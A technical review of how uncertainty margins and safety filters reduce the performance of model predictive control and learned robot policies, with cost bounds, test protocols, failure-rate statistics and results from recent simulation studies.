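MPC plans ahead with its model, so a model error affects every step of the plan. A longer horizon takes more of the future into account but gives prediction errors more time to grow. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, analyse this trade-off for MPC that treats its estimated model as exact. An engineer can calculate the model-error terms in their cost bound from the estimated model and a limit on its error, without knowing the true system.

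Their later paper on certainty-equivalence MPC extends the analysis to nonlinear systems. Apart from a cap on v, the bound that Liu and colleagues prove on the ratio of the controller's cost to that of an oracle with the true model is

ratio ≤ (1 + v) / (1 − h − p)

The term h is the loss from planning only N steps ahead, and it shrinks roughly as 1/N. The term p comes from the error in predicting the next state, and v is the relative difference between the two models' costs for the best plan. Both p and v are zero when the model is exact. The controller is guaranteed to be stable if h + p is less than 1.

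Suppose h = 0.2, p = 0.1 and v = 0.05, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If the model error doubles and p and v double with it, the ratio rises to 1.83. Another doubling raises it to 3. A third doubling makes h + p equal 1, so the bound no longer applies. The loss may be nearly proportional to the error at first, but the bound rises steeply as the stability condition becomes harder to meet.

The effect of the horizon depends on L, the factor by which the system can amplify a difference between two states in one step. If L is below 1, p stays bounded for any horizon N, although v can still grow in proportion to N. If L is above 1, both can grow as fast as L^(2N). With L = 1.2, extending the horizon from 10 to 20 steps halves h but can multiply p and v by 38. The best horizon for an uncertain model may therefore be much shorter than for an exact one. Liu and colleagues suggest starting tuning from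 the horizon that minimises their bound, but warn that it is generally not the true optimum.

They tested the bound on a simulated nonlinear system with two state variables and a limited input. The bound held but was conservative. The true ratio grew linearly for small model errors and quadratically above an error of about 0.005. The linear growth differs from the results for the regulator, probably because MPC with a short horizon is not optimal even when its model is exact. The slope of the cost is then not zero at the starting point, so a small error can have a first-order effect even when no limit on the state is active.

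The bound cannot be used to calculate how the cost of a safety margin changes with the horizon, because the analysis leaves out limits on the state.

### When no plan remains

These growth rates hold only if a suitable controller exists. Mania and colleagues give an example in which a small estimation error leaves no such controller. The true system follows x_next = x + εu, and the estimated one follows x_next = x. The two differ by only ε, but the input has no effect in the estimated system, so no controller can stabilise it. A robust design fails for the same reason if its uncertainty set contains the estimated system. The error a design can tolerate therefore depends on the system, and no single value is safe for all systems.

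Domain randomisation, which averages the cost over models, also has a threshold unless its designer leaves out the difficult models. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise a set of models with positive probability, however small.

With limits on the state, model error can rule out every safe plan while the cost is still moderate. Suppose the furnace's engineer can also cool it and uses feedback that corrects the whole deviation at every step. Her highest safe target is 0.95 − ε, so each 0.01 of model error lowers earnings by 1. At an error of 0.45, the target is 0.5 and the furnace still earns 50. Just above 0.45, no target is safe. Because the loss per 0.01 of error stays at 1 up to this point, she can't tell from it that the next increase will leave no safe plan.

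Better feedback could not raise this threshold. The possible next temperatures from a temperature x span a width of 2εx + 0.1. Once ε exceeds 0.45, this width is greater than x for every temperature up to 1, so the next temperature could fall below 0 or rise above x whatever heat the controller chooses. Repeated rises could eventually carry it past 1. Only a controller that learned more about the value of a while running could do better.

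Other thresholds come from the design method. For example, the lumped bound rules out every target for the furnace even though safe ones remain. An engineer can find such a threshold by raising the assumed error until the planner fails. She should then repeat the test with a less conservative method, which may find a plan without new data.

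## Measuring the cost on the running system

A calculated performance loss depends on the model and its uncertainty set, and the running system may match neither. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied safety filters for simulated robots with policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. They set each margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out data. For some trained quadrotor policies, the margin covered only 3% of the errors because those policies chose actions unlike the ones in the data. An engineer therefore has to run the system with several margins and measure how much each one reduces performance and how many violations it prevents.

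### A test protocol

1. Fix the task, the starting states and the definition of a violation before the first run.
2. Choose margins from well below the calculated one to well above it. In simulation, include a margin of zero.
3. Run every margin on the same random seeds, so that each one faces the same starting states and disturbances.
4. For every run, record the return (the total reward), any violations and whether the system finished its task.
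5. Plot average return against the violation rate for all margins, with confidence intervals for both.

The definition of a violation has to stay the same when the margin changes. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that can short-circuit a battery if the object it carries comes close to both terminals at once. They counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals, whatever margin the filter used. When they rescored the same runs at 50 millimetres, the ranking of two filters reversed.

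Some starting states make a violation unavoidable, so they need a separate score. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated object that had to stay within a fixed distance of a centre point. In 350 of 4,096 starting states, the object was already moving too fast to stop in time. For these, the paper measured how far it went past the limit.

Testing both margins on the same seeds reduces the number of runs needed. If each margin's returns have standard deviation σ and the two margins' returns on the same seed have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for separate seeds. With a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as many runs give the same precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, Cao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the seeds where one filter succeeds and the other fails. If there are 20 such seeds and one filter succeeds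 on 15 of them, two equally good filters would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

The whole curve matters because the same margin can restrict a policy much more in one design than in another. Cao and colleagues compared a rule that keeps the object away from each terminal with one that only forbids being close to both. At a margin of 20 millimetres, the first rule would have rejected 10.9% of the policy's actions and the second 0.2%. But when they varied each rule's margin, the two rules produced nearly the same curve of task success against hazards.

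### How little a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p, it completes n independent runs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this probability has to be at most 5% when p = 0.001. That requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

or 2,995 runs without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 runs. After 100 clean runs the failure rate could still be 3%, and after ten it could be 26%. A limit of one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Steps within a run do not count as separate runs, since the errors in them usually depend on each other.

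A record without violations also applies only to the conditions tested, however many runs it includes. In 250 runs of a three-dimensional quadrotor tracking task, Kushwaha and Biron's main method never violated a limit that its filter protected. When they made the quadrotor 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every run. Its thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used half of the available correction.

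Trying many margins and keeping the one with the best record introduces another error, because the winner may have been lucky. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, allow for this with the formula

runs ≥ (1/q) · (r − 1 + L + √(2(r − 1)L)), where L = ln(MK/δ)

Here M is the number of candidate controllers and K the number of performance measures. The formula guarantees that a new run will be worse than the r-th worst test run with probability at most q, and δ is the chance that the test runs were unrepresentative and this guarantee fails. With 54 candidates, two measures, r = 5, q = 3% and δ = one in a million, the formula gives 1,156 runs per candidate. A single candidate would need 977, so testing all 54 raises the number of runs per candidate by only 18%.

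An ordinary test is not valid if an engineer checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they look good, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a test that stays valid however often she checks. To test whether errors exceed a margin less than 10% of the time, she starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin and by 0.55 after each step in which it does not. If the true risk of exceeding the margin is always at least 10%, the score is not expected to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

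The score takes 62 clean steps to reach 20, whereas a test with a fixed length would need 29. A multiplier of 1.11 would also bring the score to 20 in 29 steps, but a single error larger than the margin would permanently reduce it to zero. The test shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point while it ran. Trakas and colleagues therefore need a separate limit on how much the risk can rise afterwards.

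### What filtered controllers lost

Kushwaha and Biron tested margins of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times a reference margin, starting with the largest. A margin passed if at most 8 of its 300 new runs were unsafe. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last margin that had passed. For three of the robots, the table compares the original margin with the one they kept.

| Simulated robot | Steps close to a limit | Unsafe runs, original margin | Unsafe runs, tested margin | Return, original margin | Return, tested margin |
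|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 3D tracking | At most 3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 214 | 214 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 99% | 28.0% | 0.1% | 2,710 | 1,878 |
| Walker (two-legged walker) | 69% | 79.7% | 0.1% | 2,546 | 318 |

The quadrotor passed even with a margin of zero, so its original margin did not reduce its performance. The runner and the walker had a speed limit and got higher returns by moving faster, so they operated close to the limit most of the time. The walker lost 88% of its return, largely because it moved slowly.

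A larger margin did not always make these systems safer. For a cart balancing a pole, the largest margin failed with every policy because the cart could not satisfy all the tightened limits at once. In a narrow corridor, the main method failed with every margin tested because the robot had to turn before it could push away from a wall, and its filter looked only one step ahead. In another test, where the researchers varied a quadrotor's weight, delays and other conditions at random, the tested margins improved performance, raising the average return from 184 to 188 because fewer runs failed.

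Zhang and colleagues measured a more gradual trade-off on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering a protected area. A setting in a standard barrier filter limits how quickly the robot may approach the area. At 0, the filter blocks any command that would bring the robot closer. Each row of the table covers 4,096 runs.

| Filter | Safe runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
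| Barrier filter, setting 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Barrier filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier filter, setting 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| FAITH, a learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Tightening the setting from 5 to 1 prevents most of the remaining violations and lowers the return by only 11. The next step, to 0.1, lowers the return by 180 per run and prevents about ten violations in 4,096 runs, so each violation avoided sacrifices as much return as 31 runs produce. The last step lowers the return again without any measured gain in safety. FAITH was as safe as the strict settings, with about the same return as setting 1. However, its policy was trained together with its filter, while the barrier filter corrected a finished policy, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

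In a second task, the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run. FAITH was safe in 85.45% of runs and the best barrier filter in 84.52%, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH's return was 31% lower, because it let the robot fall over to keep it out of the protected area.

Recording only violations would hide such losses. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) tested a filter in a simulated parking task that follows the policy's most likely manoeuvre and plans one second ahead. The car had no collisions in 100 scenarios, but it never reached a parking space. With the paper's own filter, which considers all of the policy's candidate manoeuvres, the car also had no collisions and reached a space in 98 scenarios.

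If the controller learns while it runs, failures during training count too. Eisele and colleagues report both failures and return over ten random seeds. Their filtered learner had at least 100 times fewer failures than the alternatives on two simulated robots, but a similar learner without a filter consistently achieved a higher return.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Gracia and colleagues came closer to an industrial setting by running MPC on a Siemens industrial controller connected to a simulated chemical reactor. Without back-off, 3.1% of runs violated a limit on temperature, concentration or production rate. A moderate back-off from all three limits reduced this to 0.5%, and doubling the temperature back-off reduced it to 0.2%. With the moderate back-off, the reactor often produced less than it safely could have.

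*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) varies a related setting on a physical electric motor. The setting caps the share of the remaining distance to a limit that the motor may cover in one step. At 20% the filter intervenes early and smoothly, and at 100% it lets the motor go straight to the limit. The setting changes when the filter acts but does not add a margin for model error. Zhang and colleagues also ran FAITH on a real humanoid, but only as a demonstration without failure statistics.

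### An oversized bound in aircraft separation

For the furnace, assuming too large an error lowers earnings but never reduces safety. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) found that it can make a system of delivery drones less safe. They simulated about 65 drones per run on routes that cross and merge. A learned policy keeps the drones apart by telling each one to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counts as a near collision.

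The policy was trained with accurate satellite navigation. In the tests, the maximum errors were 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed, both multiplied by a severity between 0 and 1. An adversary chose the errors that best concealed danger, so the results apply better to deliberate interference than to ordinary noise.

The true severity is unknown, so the safeguard uses an assumed value. It then gives the policy the most dangerous traffic data consistent with the reported positions. For an assumed severity of 0.7, this data can place two drones up to 84 metres closer together than reported and make them appear to approach each other faster. The policy responds to the altered data as it would to real traffic.

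With an assumed severity of 0.1, the safeguard gave little protection once the true severity reached 0.25. With 0.7, it worked well at every severity above zero:

| True severity | Near collisions per run, no safeguard | Near collisions per run, assumed severity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

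When navigation was accurate, the safeguard increased the rate of near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08. An assumed severity of 1.0 also produced more near collisions than using no safeguard when navigation was accurate. Zongo and Wei attribute this to false alarms. Two drones 150 metres apart can appear to be 30 metres apart, so the policy reacts to a conflict that does not exist. Since the drones can change only their speed, an unnecessary slowdown may bring one closer to the traffic behind it or delay it so that it conflicts with other traffic at the next crossing.

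The formula for the altered positions may add to the problem, because it moves the drones by a fixed distance even if that carries them past each other. With an assumed severity of 1.0, a drone 100 metres ahead along one axis appears 20 metres behind, so speeding up might look like the right response.

Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the increase from 0.02 to 0.08 means eight near collisions instead of two. If the underlying rates were equal, a difference at least that large would occur about 11% of the time. The reduction from 67 to 8 at the highest severity is far too large to be due to chance.

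Whether the safeguard helps overall depends on how often navigation is poor. It adds 0.06 near collisions per run when navigation is accurate and prevents 0.17 per run when navigation is degraded at a severity of 0.25. With just these two conditions, the safeguard would reduce total near collisions only if navigation were degraded in more than about 26% of runs. The researchers expect the safeguard to lengthen flights and reduce traffic capacity, but did not measure either effect.

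### Splitting the measured loss

A curve shows the total loss but not its causes. In a simulator, the engineer knows the true parameters, so she can estimate the values that define the three gaps by changing one part of the design at a time. To estimate the informed optimum, she gives the controller the true model and keeps a margin only for disturbances. For the robust optimum, she keeps the full uncertainty set but uses the best planning method she can run, even if it is too slow to use in operation. For the unconstrained optimum, she removes the limits. She should repeat this for several true systems from the uncertainty set, because the gaps may differ between them.

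Each estimate is the value of the best policy she found, which may be below the true optimum, so the gap between two estimates can be too large or too small. A clairvoyant controller gives an upper limit if she can compute its best plan exactly.

Zhang and colleagues could calculate the best safe controller exactly for their moving object. It scored −219.37, where higher is better. A policy trained with an exact filter scored −219.40, and one trained with the learned filter scored −220.64, so nearly all of the small drop from the best score came from errors in the learned filter. A filter whose simplified model ignored the object's limited acceleration scored −241.39, so the simplification lowered the score far more than learning did.

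Kushwaha and Biron used the same approach to explain their quadrotor's failures. They replaced the filter's learned model with the simulator's physical model of the quadrotor at its original weight. This model's errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, but the heavier quadrotor still failed in every run, so a more accurate model of the original quadrotor would not have helped.

Jun and Joa compare their filtered returns, between 326 and 366, with the unfiltered policy's return of 528 in a car park without obstacles. This comparison does not separate the causes of the difference. Part of it comes from driving around the obstacles, which any safe controller would have to do.

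### Why intervention counts mislead

How much an override reduces performance depends heavily on the fallback. Cao and colleagues kept the rule and the margin fixed and changed only the fallback. When the arm stopped after a rejected action, its task completion rate was up to 30 percentage points lower than when it moved away from the battery. Stopping did not reduce hazards either.

Zongo and Wei also tested a filter that used the same worst-case traffic picture to override the policy's actions. With an assumed severity of 1.0 and good navigation, it overrode up to 100% of decisions without measurably improving safety. They explain that the filter evaluated only the next step, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Their successful safeguard never overrides an action, so its intervention count would be zero even though it changes how the drones fly.

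### A bound based on how far the policy shifts

Jun and Joa prove a bound that depends on how much a filter changes the policy's choices:

lost return ≤ √2 · γ · A · √D / (1 − γ)²

The discount γ sets how much future rewards count. A is the largest advantage, the most a single action can raise or lower the expected return compared with the policy's usual choice. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and original policies in any state, which measures how much their action probabilities differ.

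With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and D = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore allows a loss about 14 times the maximum possible return.

Most of this excess is avoidable. By the performance difference lemma, the change in return equals the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions. In each state, the original policy's average advantage is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D can lower that average by at most √2 · A · √D, or about 0.14 here. The discounts add up to 100, so the loss is at most about 14. This bound has only one factor of 1 − γ in the denominator and is 99 times smaller than the published one.

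Even the smaller bound limits the loss only if the divergence is finite. Jun and Joa's filter outputs a single action in each state, while a typical learned policy spreads its probability over a continuous range of actions. The divergence between the two is infinite, so neither version of the bound limits the loss.

The frequency of intervention gives a finite bound on the loss. If the filter overrides a share f of the actions, with later steps discounted, the same lemma limits the loss to 2Af / (1 − γ). For A = 1 and f = 1%, that is 2 out of a possible 100. But with rewards between 0 and 1, A can be as large as 100, for example when one override prevents the system from ever finishing its task. The bound is then 200, which is too large to be useful because the system can lose at most 100.

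## Reducing the cost without giving up the guarantee

Of the 20 that the furnace loses, 5 come from the constraint itself, and no controller or data can recover them. The other 15 come from not knowing *a* exactly and from slow feedback. Engineers have methods for recovering both of these losses, but each method's guarantee depends on its own assumptions, and a smaller margin leaves less room for any of them to be wrong.

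### Updating the uncertainty set during operation

Robust adaptive MPC repeats set-membership estimation while the controller runs, and plans each step with the latest set. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, keep an equally wide range for every uncertain parameter, so that the ranges together form a cube. At each step, their controller discards the values that conflict with recent measurements, fits a smaller cube around the rest and recalculates the tube. The tube's size s follows

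s_next = (ρ + η·L)·s + d + η·m

where ρ is the feedback factor, η the largest parameter error and d the largest disturbance. L and m measure how strongly a parameter error acts on the deviation and on the planned state. For the furnace, ρ is 0.5, L is 1, d is 0.05 and m is the target z. This gives the same state-dependent margin as before, except that η now shrinks as data arrive.

Changing the model during operation could invalidate the plan from the previous step, because the new model predicts a different path. Köhler and colleagues prevent this by letting the centre of the cube move only as far as its half-width shrinks. Suppose the range for a narrows from 0.85–0.95 to 0.88–0.95. The centre moves by 0.015, from 0.9 to 0.915, and the half-width shrinks by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.035. The new tube then lies inside the old one, so the rest of the old plan is still safe. With several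 parameters, a smaller cube may stick out of the old one, and the method then shifts it back inside.

The adaptive controller was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, whose stiffness was known only to within a factor of three. The mass had to move back and forth between two positions, both close to a limit. The adaptive controller tracked these positions much more closely than the same controller with a fixed set, and the updates added only about 2% to the computing time. The evidence for better tracking is a plot of the two paths, with no figure for the cost.

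Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, measured the performance loss on a similar task. They ran the adaptive controller 20 times from the same starting state and let it keep its smaller set from run to run. Its cost in the last run was 159, which is 18% above the 135 achieved by the best controller that knew the true parameters and had to guard only against disturbances. The test did not include a fixed set, so it does not show how much adaptation had already reduced the cost.

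The guarantee holds only if the disturbance bound is correct and the parameters stay constant. If the parameters drift slowly, the engineer can widen the parameter set at each step by the largest possible change. A biased sensor is harder to handle. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, estimated two coefficients from readings with noise of up to 0.4, then repeated the test with a constant bias of 0.05. The set shrank until it no longer contained the true coefficients, and a controller would have relied on this wrong set until it became empty after 13 readings. A least-squares estimate was hardly affected by the bias.

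### Separate models for safety and performance

Aswani and colleagues avoid this risk by never using the learned model to check safety. Their controller predicts the outcome of each plan twice with the same inputs. It uses a nominal model with a fixed error bound to check the plan against the tightened limits, and the learned model to predict how well the plan will perform. The learned model can be any function, including a neural network, and can change at every step. If a safe plan exists at the start, the system stays within its limits however wrong the learned model is.

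The old bound is worth keeping even when a better model is available, because a learned correction without proven accuracy can add to the worst-case error. If the correction to the furnace model could be as large as 0.03 in either direction, the total error bound would rise from 0.1 to 0.13 and the margin from 0.2 to 0.26.

The method therefore leaves the margin unchanged. It doesn't improve the furnace's performance, because the best target there is at the tightened limit whatever the learned model predicts. It helps when the best operating point is further inside the limit. Suppose the best temperature were 0.7 and a were really 0.93. A controller using the nominal model would aim for 0.7 but average about 0.745. With the learned model, it would aim for about 0.66 to average 0.7. Aswani and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied data, the controller's actions converge to those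 of MPC that uses the true dynamics.

Sinha and colleagues use the learned model to counteract the error, whereas many robust adaptive methods treat a learned error term as a disturbance and keep a margin for its whole range. More data make the term more certain but do not shrink its range. If the engineer learned that a is exactly 0.95 but kept 0.9 in her model, the error of 0.05·x would still reach 0.05 and the margin would stay at 0.2. If she subtracted 0.05·x from the heat instead, only the disturbance would remain and the margin would fall to 0.1.

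In a simulation of a mass pushed along a line, this controller could handle an error term more than twice as large as a standard adaptive controller could. Where both found a plan, they performed similarly, so the main benefit was that this controller could handle a wider range of situations. Cancelling the error uses part of the input's range. The input cannot cancel errors in directions it does not reach, so the controller treats those as a disturbance. The guarantee assumes that the error term is a weighted sum of known functions, and a wrong choice of functions can make the estimated set exclude the true error term.

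### Improving the feedback and the plan

For the furnace, stronger feedback helps more than halving the model error. If the controller removes 0.7 of each deviation instead of 0.4, the feedback factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Change | Margin | Earnings | Largest correction to the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Model error halved to 0.025 | 0.15 | 85 | 0.06 |
| Feedback factor lowered to 0.2 | 0.125 | 87.5 | 0.0875 |
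| Both | 0.094 | 90.6 | 0.066 |

The largest correction hardly rises, because the controller reacts more strongly to deviations that are now smaller. But the heater's maximum must rise slightly, from 0.16 to 0.175, because the furnace also runs hotter. With a maximum of 0.17, the engineer would have to choose weaker feedback or a lower target.

A more exact tube can also reduce the loss from approximation, but it can require far more computation. Köhler and colleagues calculated the tube around the same planned path with several methods. Their own method gave a size of 0.87 at the end of the plan and used 30 variables, while the most exact method gave 0.75 and used 18,173. A simplified formula with fewer constraints gave 2.48, so saving a little computation can make the tube much larger.

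Petrenz and colleagues enlarged the terminal set, where each plan must end, by building it from the controller's own past plans. Their earlier controller had to plan at least 22 steps ahead to reach its terminal set. The new one stores each planned state with the size of the tube there. A new plan can end at any weighted average of these stored points, because the same weighted average of the old plans gives a safe way to continue. The controller also stores the worst-case cost of continuing from each state, which it uses to estimate the cost beyond its planning horizon.

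| Controller | Steps planned ahead | Cost in the last run | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust adaptive MPC | 25 | 159 | 11.9 s |
| With learned terminal set and cost | 18 | 139 | 8.0 s |
| With learned terminal set and cost | 12 | 140 | 3.6 s |
| With learned terminal set and cost | 8 | 149 | 1.8 s |
| With learned terminal set and cost | 6 | 161 | 1.3 s |
| Best controller that knows the parameters | Unlimited | 135 | |

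The version with 18 steps recovers 20 of the 24 that the adaptive controller lost. Both controllers shrink their sets in the same way, so the improvement comes from better planning. The method works only for linear systems that repeat a task from the same start, and it needs one complete safe plan to begin with. In other settings, the average of safe plans can be unsafe, as when one plan passes an obstacle on the left, another passes it on the right, and their average runs into it.

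### Tuning the margins on simulated runs

A tube protects each plan against the worst case, even though the controller replaces that plan one step later. Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2024), in *Closed-loop Performance Optimization of Model Predictive Control with Robustness Guarantees*, therefore choose the margins by their effect on complete runs. They simulate the controller and differentiate the result with respect to each margin and to the weights in the planner's cost function. They have to differentiate through every planning problem in the run, because each plan affects the states from which later plans start.

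The tuning first finds the settings that perform best on the nominal model. It next changes them as little as possible until all of several hundred sampled runs with random disturbances and model errors stay within the limits. The scenario approach then bounds the chance that a new run will violate a limit.

On a linear system with a known model, the tuned controller had an average cost of 215.6, compared with 435.1 for a standard tube controller. Neither violated a limit in 1,000 new runs. This comparison overstates the value of tuning the margins, because the tuned controller guarantees only that at most 6.3% of runs will violate a limit, while the tube controller has a worst-case guarantee. The tuned controller also used a tuned cost function and a different horizon.

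A second test shows how much the protection reduced performance. A cart had to move into position quickly while keeping a pendulum nearly upright. With the settings from the first stage, the average cost was 293.5, but every run violated a limit. With the final settings, the cost was 330.2, and none of 1,000 new runs violated a limit. Safety therefore raised the cost by 12.5% relative to an unsafe baseline.

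The guarantee covers runs of a fixed length, 120 steps for the cart, and holds only if future disturbances, model errors and starting states follow the same distributions as the samples.

### Training a policy with its safety filter

When a designer adds a filter to a finished policy, the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Training the policy with the filter in place lets it learn what happens after each proposal. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect filter, the trained policy can perform as well as the best safe policy.

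Their definition of a perfect filter starts from the largest possible safe set. An action is safe if every next state it could lead to is in this set. A perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

1. Whatever action the policy proposes, the filter's output is a safe action.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The proof compares two ways of choosing the best action. Let r be the immediate reward, γ the discount on future rewards and V(s) the best achievable return from state s. Without a filter, but with only safe actions allowed,

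V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(next state) ]

With the filter φ, the policy may propose anything, and the system carries out φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(next state) ]

The first condition ensures that φ never outputs an unsafe action, and the second ensures that it can output any safe action if the policy proposes it. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions, so the two equations are the same. Because γ is less than 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered system is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

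The trained system can reach the informed optimum defined earlier, where the filter lowers performance no more than the constraint itself does. The theorem also guarantees safety throughout training, provided every run starts in the safe set.

The furnace example shows why it matters to train the policy with the filter in place. Suppose the engineer knows that a is 0.9. A heat u then keeps the furnace within its upper limit if 0.9·x + u is at most 0.95. If the filter replaces an excessive heat with the highest safe one, a policy that always outputs full heat will hold the furnace at an average of 0.95. If the filter instead falls back on the lowest safe heat, the same policy will keep the furnace near the bottom of its range. A policy trained with the second filter would learn to output exactly 0.95 − 0.9·x and perform as well as with the first. The theorem assumes that the fallback is safe,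 but not that it performs well.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. They trained each method with five random seeds and compared two filters:

- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback. It allows the action only if the car can come almost to a stop safely.
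- The value filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the state is safe.

The car never violated a limit during training with the rollout filter. It sometimes did with the value filter, but less often than with two common methods that use no filter. Both filtered policies eventually performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, the policy with the rollout filter learned faster and achieved a higher return than the others, probably because it wasted less training on crashes.

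A safe policy cannot beat the true unconstrained optimum, so the higher return means the unfiltered methods had not found their best policies. One of them also ended a run at the first violation, which already discouraged unsafe driving. Zhang and colleagues' moving-object experiment is a cleaner test because they could calculate the best safe score exactly. A policy trained with an exact filter almost reached that score.

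### What an imperfect filter changes

A filter built on a learned model will usually fail both conditions. It forbids some safe actions because it has to account for model error, and it may permit some unsafe ones because its estimate of that error is wrong.

The first failure leaves a performance loss from uncertainty, which remains even after training with the filter removes the loss from a badly matched policy. The proof still holds if the filter allows only some of the safe actions, as long as it leaves those unchanged and never outputs any others. Training then finds the best policy among those the filter allows. For the furnace, a filter that must be safe for every a from 0.85 to 0.95 allows a heat of at most 0.95 − 0.95·x. If a is really 0.9, the furnace averages about 0.905 instead of 0.95.

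The second failure removes the guarantee. If a is really 0.97, the same filter allows temperatures of up to 1.02. Training may make such errors more frequent, since reinforcement learning favors the actions that earn the most reward, including any that the filter wrongly allows. Some of Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor policies had likewise moved to actions where the filter's margin covered very few of the errors.

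Oh and colleagues did not test this case. Their rollout filter could try each action in the simulator, so it had no model error to allow for. Their value filter did make errors, but the researchers chose its threshold by trying several values and keeping the one that gave high returns and few violations.

The theorem also assumes that the filter stays the same during training. A filter that updates its uncertainty set changes the environment the policy is learning in, so the convergence result no longer applies directly. One solution is to update the filter only between rounds of training.

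### Filters that look ahead

The usual filter makes the smallest correction that is safe at the current step. This may lead to larger corrections later, as when a driver stays on course until the last moment and then has to swerve. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, add an estimate of future corrections to a barrier filter. They train a neural network W to predict the total squared correction that the filter will still have to make from a given state. At each step the filter then looks for a safe action that satisfies

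W(next state) − W(current state) + current correction ≤ η + slack

where η is a small tolerance. In other words, a correction now should pay for itself by reducing later ones. The filter may exceed the tolerance by using slack, at a penalty, but it can never relax the safety condition. A poor estimate from the network can therefore make the corrections larger without making the system unsafe.

In one simulated flight past two obstacles, the nominal controller's first command was safe, so the usual filter left it alone. The new filter made a correction of 0.72 immediately, which lowered the predicted future corrections by 0.70. Over the whole flight, the total fell from 218.0 to 93.6, and the smallest distance to an obstacle rose from 6 to 22 centimetres. The averages over 100 starting states that the researchers had not used for training were similar:

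| Filter | Average total correction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Usual barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.3 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned look-ahead | 101.3 | 3.3 ms |
| MPC filter planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 25.0 ms |

The learned filter made smaller total corrections than the usual one from every starting state, and two more networks trained from different random starts gave nearly the same average. Adding up the inequality over a flight cancels all the W terms except the first and the last, which gives an upper limit on the total correction. This limit was 100.7 for the flight above.

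All the filters reached the goal safely in every run, so the test shows a reduction in corrections but no gain in completed tasks. The network was trained for one nominal controller and one arrangement of obstacles, and the reduction could disappear if either changed. The safety condition also assumed an exact model and no disturbances. On a real system it would need a margin for errors in the next predicted state, however good the look-ahead was.

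### Shaping the uncertainty set around the decision

An uncertainty set can have the right coverage and still protect against errors that hardly matter. Suppose a plan runs close to two limits with shadow prices of 100 and 10. The errors towards each limit are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the engineer accepts a total violation chance of 5%. If she divides this equally, both margins are 0.196 and they reduce the plan's objective by about 21.6. If she allows 4.7% for the first limit and 0.3% for the second, the margins are 0.167 and 0.275 and the loss is 19.5, about 10% less for the same total allowance.

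Decision-focused training automates this choice. A model outputs the shape of the set for each situation, the planner makes a plan that withstands every possibility in the set, and training adjusts the shape to lower the plan's cost. Training can use the same kind of derivatives that Zuliani and colleagues use to tune their margins.

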